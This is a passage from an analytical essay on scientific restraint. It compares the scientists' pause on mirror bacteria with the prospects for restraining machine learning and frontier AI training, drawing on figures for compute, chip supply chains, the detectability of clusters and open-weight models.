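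The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life*, called for international guardrails well before anyone can create a mirror organism. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by organisers of the Singapore meeting, dates the brief to March 2026 and reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has gone further and called for a precautionary global moratorium. In July 2026 the US government classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, for which it prohibits federal funding.

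On 31 July the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The strategy recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, and start now on legislation and treaties, because they take a long time. It also recommends that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Matching a rival's mirror life programme would protect nobody, unlike matching its atomic bomb programme, because a mirror organism could endanger every country, whoever made it.

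The Singapore meeting took place on 28 and 29 September 2026. According to its organisers, there was still no globally binding ban, and many existing restrictions applied only to publicly funded work. Soon afterwards, *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, described a proposal by *The Economist* that countries agree not to fund mirror organisms, monitor orders for unusual biochemical components, and restrict AI systems that might help with such research. In less than two years, the scientists had gained wide support and a funding ban in one major country, but no treaty.

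### Where scientists still disagree

Few scientists have argued publicly for building mirror bacteria. Scientists disagree mainly about how strong the evidence of danger is and how early to stop research that could lead to such bacteria.

Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so predictions about one rely on theory and on experiments with mirror molecules. Participants at the Washington workshop asked whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, whether predators would eat them, and how quickly immune systems would respond. One participant suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. According to kz24.news, British scientific advisers have noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

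Researchers can answer some of these questions safely. Workshop participants proposed testing agreed mirror components in animals or in small laboratory-grown tissues, and Adamala and colleagues also wanted such work to go ahead without anyone making a mirror bacterium. These tests could greatly weaken the case for a ban if they showed that immune systems recognise mirror molecules well. But they could not settle the matter completely because, as the Singapore organisers point out, some predictions, including those about ecological spread, cannot be confirmed without creating the organism. A ban that could be lifted only once people were certain would therefore be permanent.

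That may be acceptable, because a permanent ban would sacrifice little. Adamala and colleagues expected few benefits from mirror bacteria beyond a way to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make by other means. The inequality d × H > (1 − d) × B is then easy to satisfy even if d is small. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA in 1974 would have deprived the world of genetically engineered insulin, but nobody has named anything comparable that only mirror bacteria could provide. A similar ban on ordinary synthetic cells would be harder to defend, because they have many possible uses. A National Academies committee found in *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) that such cells do not generally bring fundamentally new categories of risk, and recommended oversight that adapts as evidence comes in. The committee treated mirror life as a hypothetical case that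 shows why governance discussions may need to begin before a technology exists.

Kalra and colleagues doubt that adaptive oversight can work for mirror life, because there are few reliable early warning signs and, by the time an experiment first succeeds, it might be too late to contain the result. Their doubt is consistent with Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, although that limit is also adaptive. If a single step is irreversible and possibly catastrophic, the regulator should keep the cap at zero until there is evidence to justify loosening it, rather than wait for evidence before imposing it.

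The harder dispute is over how early in the research to draw the line, since the techniques that could lead to a mirror bacterium also produce useful mirror molecules. At the Washington workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that making a mirror ribosome (the molecular machine that builds proteins) might be a red line. Another participant replied, in effect, that large technical hurdles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. James Smith of the Dialogues Fund wanted clear milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence, but the microbiologist Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on measures for reducing the risk.

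According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation, prefers a few clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global rules. The Singapore organisers would instead increase scrutiny step by step as research comes closer to a self-replicating organism. Narrow lines are easier to agree on and to check, as Asilomar's short agenda suggests. But if the line is close to the finished organism, many groups may be able to reach it before anyone has to stop, and each would then need only one more step to make the organism.

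### Why agreement came easily, and what is still untested

Only a few groups wanted to build mirror cells. Katarzyna Adamala, the first author of the *Science* article, said in 2025 that virtually everyone in this community had agreed not to. Two of her co-authors wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, all research with that goal had stopped. They were in a good position to know, but they were also promoting the agreement, and nobody has inspected laboratories to check. Kalra and colleagues wrote a year later that some laboratories had stated the goal of making a viable mirror cell, though they may have meant statements from before the warning. Even so, "virtually everyone" leaves room for exceptions, and a single laboratory could defeat the agreement.

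Little money was also at stake. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two federal grants for mirror cells, both from 2019 and together worth nearly $4 million. It noted interest from the European Union and China but could not verify any funding totals. No company had a product like Genentech's insulin to defend. Unlike the French physicists of 1939, the biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria had little funding to lose, and they could continue nearly all their other work, including useful research on mirror molecules.

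Some of the warning's authors had wanted to build a mirror organism themselves, much as Berg had planned the kind of experiment he warned against in 1974. This made them harder to dismiss as outsiders or rivals, a problem Szilárd had faced. The authors came from ten countries, including China.

These conditions fit the version of the early-restraint argument in which each costly new subfield brings a new chance for early restraint. Synthetic biology has many laboratories, but its researchers could still agree about one expensive goal that few of them had pursued. Mirror life doesn't show which condition mattered most, because the number of groups, the money and the benefits were all small at once.

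Mirror life is also an incomplete test of restraint, because no group can make a mirror bacterium yet. The scientists have given up a long-term ambition, which is easier than refusing to do an experiment that is ready to run. If one of them changes their mind this year, nothing dangerous will follow. Restraint will be properly tested when a laboratory can make a mirror bacterium and has to decide whether to do it.

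By then many more groups may be close to being able to make a mirror cell. Work on synthetic cells and mirror molecules is continuing, as Adamala and colleagues wanted. A University of Minnesota team announced in 2026 that it had built a simple cell, known as SpudCell, out of parts that were not alive. The cell could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell is not a mirror cell and is not alive in the usual sense, but it shows that the neighbouring fields are advancing. A new method might suddenly let many of their laboratories take the final step, just as one enzyme did for recombinant DNA. The Singapore organisers also cite a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI more powerful than any today could considerably shorten the time needed.

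The agreement also has no end date. Ten groups that each had a 1% yearly risk of breaking it would very probably all keep to a seven-month pause, like the one in 1974, but there is only a 5% chance that all ten would keep to it for 30 years. If each group's risk were 0.1% a year, the chance would be 74%, which is still low when a single failure would defeat the agreement. Voluntary promises are therefore unlikely to be enough once the capability exists, even if the number of groups never grows. The scientists who made the promises seem to agree, since they have also asked for laws and for controls on materials.

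Control over funding is a weaker tool here than it was for recombinant DNA, where the NIH paid for most of the research. No single agency pays for synthetic biology worldwide, and a private laboratory that wanted to make a mirror bacterium would have no grant to lose. Kalra and colleagues write that some people might still want to make one despite the warning, because they reject the evidence, believe they can control the organism, or imagine that it would make a usable weapon.

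Commercial pressure is more likely to begin with work near the limit of what is permitted. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one "right-handed" amino acid, and etelcalcetide, a treatment for dialysis patients, is made almost entirely of them. If mirror drugs become a large business, companies will want cheaper ways to make larger and more complex mirror molecules, including some of the components that Adamala and colleagues would restrict.

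## Whether machine learning as a whole can still be restrained

Machine learning researchers would have to give up methods they already use, whereas the biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria did so before anyone could make them. In machine learning, computers learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and nearly all of today's best-known AI systems depend on it.

### How fast the field has grown

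The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. At that rate, the yearly number doubles about every eight years. In 2024 it grew by only 6.3%, a rate that would double it in about 11 years, not much faster than science as a whole.

The main conferences have grown much faster. Until 2014, submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, took about a decade to double, but they then rose more than fivefold in six years, according to Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 21,575 submissions for 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 12,107 submissions that year, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and 24,661 the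 next, according to ICML (2026). Submissions to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, rose less sharply, by 24% in a year, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

| Series | First count | Last count | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2013–2024 | 102,000 | 258,000 | 8.2 years |
| NeurIPS submissions, 2001–2014 | 650 | 1,678 | 9.5 years |
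| NeurIPS submissions, 2014–2020 | 1,678 | 9,467 | 2.4 years |
| NeurIPS submissions, 2020–2025 | 9,467 | 21,575 | 4.2 years |
| CVPR submissions, 2025–2026 | About 13,000 | 16,092 | 3.2 years |
| ICML submissions, 2025–2026 | 12,107 | 24,661 | 1 year |

The number of researchers is very unlikely to have doubled in one year, so ICML's jump probably has other causes. One is that people can now write papers with language models. The organisers of another large conference, ICLR (2026), received 19,525 valid submissions and found that many of them cited papers that do not exist. About 20% of that year's submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and for 2027 ICLR has limited each person to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

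Attendance is a better guide to the number of people, although it includes those who only watch online. NeurIPS (2025) lists 3,852 attendees for 2015, and Stanford HAI gives about 26,400 for 2025. Attendance therefore doubled every 3.6 years on average, slower than the youngest fields that Bettencourt and colleagues modelled but about four times as fast as science overall.

### When the field was small enough

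Nobody has counted the groups that do machine learning research, but ICLR's 18,054 reviewers allow a rough estimate. If they worked in groups of 20, there were about 900 groups. Under the compliance formula, the chance that all of them hold back is below 50%, even if each group has only a 0.1% chance of not holding back.

If the chance is 1%, the limit is 69 groups. If the number of groups has grown in proportion to NeurIPS submissions, machine learning had 69 groups in about 2013. Assuming that the average group had ten reviewers instead of 20 moves the date to about 2004. The true date may be even earlier, because each group probably used to write fewer papers.

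In those years researchers had little reason to hold back. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, was an unfashionable speciality of a few university laboratories until 2012, when a program from Toronto easily won a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its developers had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. This was a clear example of the Collingridge dilemma, because the field was small enough for its members to agree on restraints, but they could not have said which ones to adopt.

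In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, brought a panel of researchers to Asilomar to discuss the long-term future of AI. Most doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. They recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, but no limits on AI research itself. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the panel had no list of specific experiments that worried them.

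The field was already growing quickly by July 2015, when more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter asking governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons. The proposed ban covered the weapons but not the research.

### The 2017 principles and GPT-2

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held another conference at Asilomar. The participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. They asked developers to cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. They also called for strict controls on systems able to improve or copy themselves rapidly, and for countries to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons.

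More than a thousand AI researchers, including leading figures at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, and California's legislature endorsed them the following year. But the principles did not call for anyone to stop an experiment, and no funder made them a condition of its grants, as the NIH had done with the rules for recombinant DNA. Laboratories gave up nothing by signing, and nobody at the conference proposed a real sacrifice, so the episode is poor evidence about whether machine learning researchers could have agreed to one at the time.

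In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version of its new language model, GPT-2, because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. The model had learned to predict the next word in a text and could write unusually fluent paragraphs. OpenAI published a much smaller version at once and larger ones in May and August. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss how to publish such work.

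Others reproduced it within months. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a similar model and would release it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a version they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They thought publication would help people prepare for misuse. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

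Some researchers had criticised the delay as a publicity stunt, or complained that it kept academics from studying the model. As a test of restraint, the delay resembles Szilárd's campaign in 1939, because personal persuasion worked on one person but was useless once somebody else disagreed. Persuasion also had to reach far more people than in 1939, since anyone with the skill and $50,000 could make the decision for everyone else.

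### Ideas that a small laboratory can test

The case that it is too late to restrain machine learning rests on three facts: researchers have published the main methods, useful experiments are cheap, and nobody can recall a model after people have copied it.

The best evidence on how much computing power experiments need comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 models or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how much arithmetic the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

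About half the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for data centres. About half would also have been possible if nobody had been allowed more total arithmetic than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no arithmetic, in some cases because they only made an existing calculation more efficient. A few of these still needed a lot of hardware to test, however.

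Eight H100s are more than ordinary consumers own, but Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no enforcement method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI, where Scher has helped to draft an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The finding is somewhat more credible because it is inconvenient for their own side.

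However, Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out their failures and understates the computing power that discovery took. He also could not include the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may need more hardware. And a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out the other half of the innovations, or at least made them harder. But researchers with a limited supply of chips would use them more carefully, and Barnett thinks that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

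Developing new ideas also takes more and more computing power. In Barnett's data, the speed of the hardware used to develop an innovation grew about 2.1-fold a year, and total computation grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a non-negligible amount. If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide than eight. The value of some ideas can't be shown on a small machine at all. Scher notes that practitioners report many ideas succeeding in small experiments and then disappointing at larger scale.

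Companies seem to be sharing less about their methods, but they do this to stay ahead of competitors, and they go on using the methods themselves. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and industry produced six of the hundred most-cited AI papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Such secrecy also tends to be temporary. Outsiders reinvented GCHQ's secret cryptography within a few years, though they did not have thousands of groups working on it, as machine learning does.

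A law could do more than voluntary silence. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this estimate speculative. Even 1% might be enough to find some of the ideas that take fewer resources to find, and a single anonymous author can make an idea available to everyone.

It is therefore too late for restraint to prevent the discovery of ideas that a small laboratory can test. Researchers or governments could slow it, but they could not rely on every group to hold back. Research that requires a large cluster can still be restrained, as long as large clusters are few and easy to find.

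### Models that are already public

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on.

These open-weight models are close behind the best models whose weights companies keep private. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January the gap had averaged four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It had earlier estimated three months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

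The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. It may also be longer in ordinary use than in public tests, because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. But even a lag of a year would leave little time to negotiate an agreement.

Most people cannot run the largest models on their own computers, even when the weights are published. *Beyond Release* (2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, needs at least eight H100s to run in a compressed form, and 12 at full precision with the longest texts it can handle. This is roughly the amount of hardware behind half of Barnett's innovations, and a university or a small company can rent it. Smaller models are much easier to run. DeepSeek trained some of them to imitate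 its reasoning model R1, and one of these runs on a personal computer.

No agreement could now withdraw these models. Publishers can take down the official copies and governments can punish businesses that use the models, but private copies would survive, as copies of Zimmermann's encryption program did. Once a model is released, restrictions can at most limit how openly people use it.

This is little evidence of whether developers could hold back their next model. Epoch AI's four-month figure reflects what a handful of companies, many of them Chinese, have chosen to release. If they all stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the public would keep the models it has, and the gap would grow as the closed models improved. One company could undo the others' restraint by continuing to publish, so the unilateralist's curse applies fully. But the companies that can publish a leading model are far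 fewer than the people who can download one.

### Large models that nobody has trained yet

No one proposes to restrain most work in machine learning. Stanford HAI counts 258,000 AI publications for 2024. About 34,000 of them dealt with generative AI, which produces text or images, and only some of those can have involved training a large new model. Medical and biological imaging was among the most popular subjects at CVPR in 2026. The research restrictions Scher considers mainly target work that would make the most capable general systems more capable. An agreement of that kind could leave a hospital's scan-reading software and most doctoral theses alone, so most people who attend NeurIPS would not have to give up any of their work.

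Most of them also could not produce a leading model if they wanted to. Academic institutions wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024, but in 2025 they produced one of the 95 models that Epoch AI rated as notable, while industry produced 87.

The main reason is the amount of arithmetic in training. Half of Barnett's innovations would have been possible under a limit of roughly 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s at their full theoretical speed could perform in a day and a half. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, which would take the same eight chips 23 years. Training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, would take them about 260 years, based on Epoch AI's more speculative estimate of the operations used. A group can therefore be able to discover a new method without being able to train the model that would make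 it dangerous.

Better methods do reduce the amount of computing that training requires. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.788 million hours of chip time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's number, but even if it is right, the same work would take eight chips about 40 years. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China, not money. The elevenfold saving let another well-equipped company catch up, but it still left such training out of reach for a typical research group.

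Open weights weaken this argument somewhat, because a group that starts from a released model does not have to repeat its training. It can adapt the model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, at a fraction of the original cost. This helps the group match or specialise existing models, but it would probably still need a great deal of its own hardware to go well beyond the best public one.

Skill is also scarce for now. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier. That could change if AI systems come to do most of the research, because an expert takes years to train, while anyone with the hardware can copy a program in minutes. Automated research would spread expertise the way EcoRI spread gene splicing, leaving hardware as the main obstacle.

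Restraint on future large models is therefore still possible, despite the growth of machine learning as a whole. An agreement would need to include the organisations able to train such models, rather than the 900 or so groups that might send papers to a conference. It would also have to remain effective while all the other groups were free to publish ideas that make large models cheaper to train.

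## Whether frontier training is a new small field

Frontier training, the training of the most capable general AI models, takes specialised chips, electricity, money, data, and staff who have managed large runs before. Many organisations have one or two of these, but few have all five. If that stays true, only a few organisations in a very large field would have to agree on restraint.

Chips are the most obvious obstacle. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 of them, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), although a few can run the finished model. Developers also need much more computing power than the final training run uses, because they first have to find out what works. Most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Dario Amodei has said that Claude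 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models of 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But Anthropic had already spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A newcomer can avoid some experimental costs by copying published designs.

Data is probably the least exclusive of the five. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a large comparison in which most older collections of web text differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three, though the makers of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. Companies do keep some valuable data private, such as the practice tasks that models learn from by trial and error.

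### How many organisations have the hardware

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It measures this in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip counts as several H100s.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
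| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These totals include the chips that serve customers, which made up about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. OpenAI's fleet had grown roughly 17-fold in two years, and the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

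The table leaves out Chinese developers. Epoch AI also studied China's six leading AI firms and found that they earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Adding those six brings the total to 11 organisations, and a few others, such as Mistral in France, might also count.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. These owners could refuse to supply a training run, much as journal editors could refuse a fission paper in 1940. However, Google and Meta train frontier models themselves, and the others earn money by renting out chips. SpaceX even rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, its direct competitors.

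The largest sites are few as well. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for November 2026:

- New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers.
- SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts.
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has about 824 megawatts.

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. By the end of 2028, five sites should each have more than 1,500 megawatts. These figures are approximate, and a developer doesn't need a whole site for one training run.

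### Who makes the chips

The supply of chips depends on even fewer companies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon.

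Nvidia's position has weakened since then. Google designs its own chips, TPUs, and Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at two million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's whole fleet had nine months earlier. But this does little to spread out manufacturing, because TSMC makes both companies' chips. In August 2026 Barnett still called the supply chain extremely concentrated.

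China is building a separate supply chain, with Huawei as its main chip designer. Huawei's biggest problem is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that argues for keeping export controls, similarly concludes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

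China's developers trail by much less than its chipmakers do, because they can also use foreign chips. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training over at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The size of the field therefore depends partly on American export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

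### How many people

Estimates of the field's size range from under 150 people to tens of millions, depending on who is counted. Scher and colleagues collected the following figures.

| Who counts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI lab would trust with an extremely expensive run | Fewer than 150 |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
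| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is partly a guess. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2, and got 2,708. They raised the total to allow for companies that don't publish such lists, including Anthropic and xAI. The lists may not be comparable, since Google named 1,135 people for Gemini 1.5, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot named 199 for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for Kimi K2. If the Chinese lists are nearly complete, a company can come close to the frontier with fewer than 200 contributors to a model.

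The wider definitions include many people who could not train a model. The hardware total, for example, includes every employee of Samsung and Intel, though Scher and colleagues think only a few thousand people in the industry may be crucial. Writing alone in 2026, Scher called tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development. This is probably the right order of magnitude for a ban on research, since the estimate includes skilled people outside the leading companies whom a secret project might recruit.

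The number of organisations matters more than the number of individuals for a limit on large training runs. None of the 5,000 could do a frontier run alone, because each would need an employer's cluster or a very rich backer, but in 1974 a single biologist with EcoRI could do one of the forbidden experiments. Counting individuals therefore makes frontier training look harder to restrain than it is, provided the limit covers only the largest runs.

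### Ideas that show their value only at large scale

Some training improvements help large developers much more than small ones, which may keep the field from growing. Gundlach and colleagues measure an improvement by the factor by which it reduces the computing needed for the same performance. This factor grows with scale for some methods and stays constant for others.

Suppose that a model's error is proportional to C^(−a) with an old method and C^(−b) with a new one, where C is the amount of computing and b is larger than a. The new method then reduces the computing needed to reach a given error by a factor proportional to C^(1−a/b), where C is the computing the old method would need. If a is three-quarters of b, this factor is ten times as large for a run with 10,000 times as much computing.

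Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real improvements behave like this by training small language models of several sizes. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy accuracy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. By contrast, smaller refinements made to transformers since 2017 reduced computing by about the same proportion at every size tested.

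They then extrapolated to larger runs. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements up to 2023 that they considered might together reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 20. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level they use for 2023, the factor would be about 3,360. Two changes accounted for 88% of this reduction on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text.

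This is a long extrapolation, since the study's largest model had 29 million parameters and leading models have hundreds of billions or more. A small error in the slopes would change the result a lot, and researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* supports the general finding. In its tests, methods that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, and these tended to be the methods with the most impact in large models.

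A small laboratory could discard a valuable idea because it seemed useless in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computing would make some improvements harder to discover as well as to use. If they are right, restraint on large training runs would also slow the progress in methods that lets smaller groups catch up.

This effect may not be reliable, for two reasons. First, the transformer is their main example of an improvement that depends on scale, yet its inventors developed it on a single machine with eight chips. It was already about eight times better in small experiments, so nobody needed a large cluster to notice the improvement. Second, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were working at ever larger scale. If governments or companies limited the size of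 training runs, researchers might look for methods that work well on small clusters instead. Past progress would then be a poor guide to progress under restraint.

### Large clusters are hard to hide

Scher and colleagues judge that clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find because of their size and power draw, and that clusters of 10,000 are probably also fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

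Smaller clusters also take much longer to train a large model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3, a leading model of early 2025. The times below are for a run of that size with chips running at half their theoretical speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume. The power figures use OpenAI's average of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Ease of finding | Time to train |
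|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110 megawatts | Easy | 54 days |
| 10,000 | 11 megawatts | Probably easy | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.1 megawatts | Uncertain | 15 years |
| 100 | 110 kilowatts | May be quite difficult | 150 years |

Repeating such a run within a year or two would require a cluster that others could probably find. A hundred chips, which draw about as much power as 90 American homes, would be much easier to hide but almost useless for training on this scale. Better methods would shorten these times.

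Outsiders can watch large AI data centers being built. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and public permits. Even the fastest take a year or more to go from empty land to operation. In 1939, by contrast, Joliot and the Columbia physicists had to judge one another's intentions from letters and news reports.

However, a photograph of a building doesn't show what its chips are being used for. The same site may serve customers one month and train a new model the next, and several companies may share it. Outsiders can count the organisations with enough hardware, but they need other evidence to know which of them are holding back.

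### Followers, rival states and money

The argument that the field is small depends on newcomers staying behind, and many have already reached a scale that only OpenAI had reached in the spring of 2023. Its GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that there were more than 30 such models by June 2025. Epoch AI's list of 33 names 12 developers, including Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. It also names 22 other models that might have passed the threshold.

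The number of developers grew from one to 12 in 27 months, doubling about every seven and a half months. This rate somewhat exaggerates the growth, because any count that starts at one rises quickly at first. Some developers also drop out, as Inflection, which trained two of the 33 models, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Even so, at this rate of growth, an agreement that depended on including everyone able to train a model like GPT-4 would soon fail.

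The field looks much smaller at the scale of the largest runs. Only two of the 33 models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had an estimate above 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI called its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It gave no figure for several leading models from OpenAI and Google, so the number of developers at that scale was probably higher than two, but still far below 12.

Newcomers have trouble catching up because the leaders keep adding computing power. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a company that took two years to match today's largest site would then have about a tenth of the computing power of the new largest site. The trend may not last, since the largest site now under construction will have only about twice the electrical power of today's largest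 when it is completed in 2028. Better chips would have to supply the rest of the growth.

Whether the number of capable groups is growing therefore depends on which models are dangerous. If only models beyond the current best are dangerous, the number may remain small for as long as the leaders stay ahead. If models become dangerous at some fixed level of capability, the number grows every year, because hardware gets cheaper and better methods reduce the computing required. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Epoch AI points out that regulators who use a computing threshold must either keep raising it or deal with a large number of models. Raising it keeps the regulated group small but leaves increasingly capable models outside the rules.

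Many organisations could also afford to enter. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that most AI computing power lies outside the leading developers, so a company with enough money could rent or buy some of it. Newcomers can start from open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones.

State support makes a newcomer's finances less important. ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence research centre, describes a Chinese project to raise national computing capacity to 300 quintillion operations a second in 2025. That figure covers many kinds of computing, so it is a poor guide to frontier training capacity. A better guide is Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If its chips ran as efficiently as in the table above, it could complete a run the size of Grok-3's in a little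 over two months. American developers have many times more hardware, but China could apparently repeat the largest runs of early 2025 with chips Huawei designed itself.

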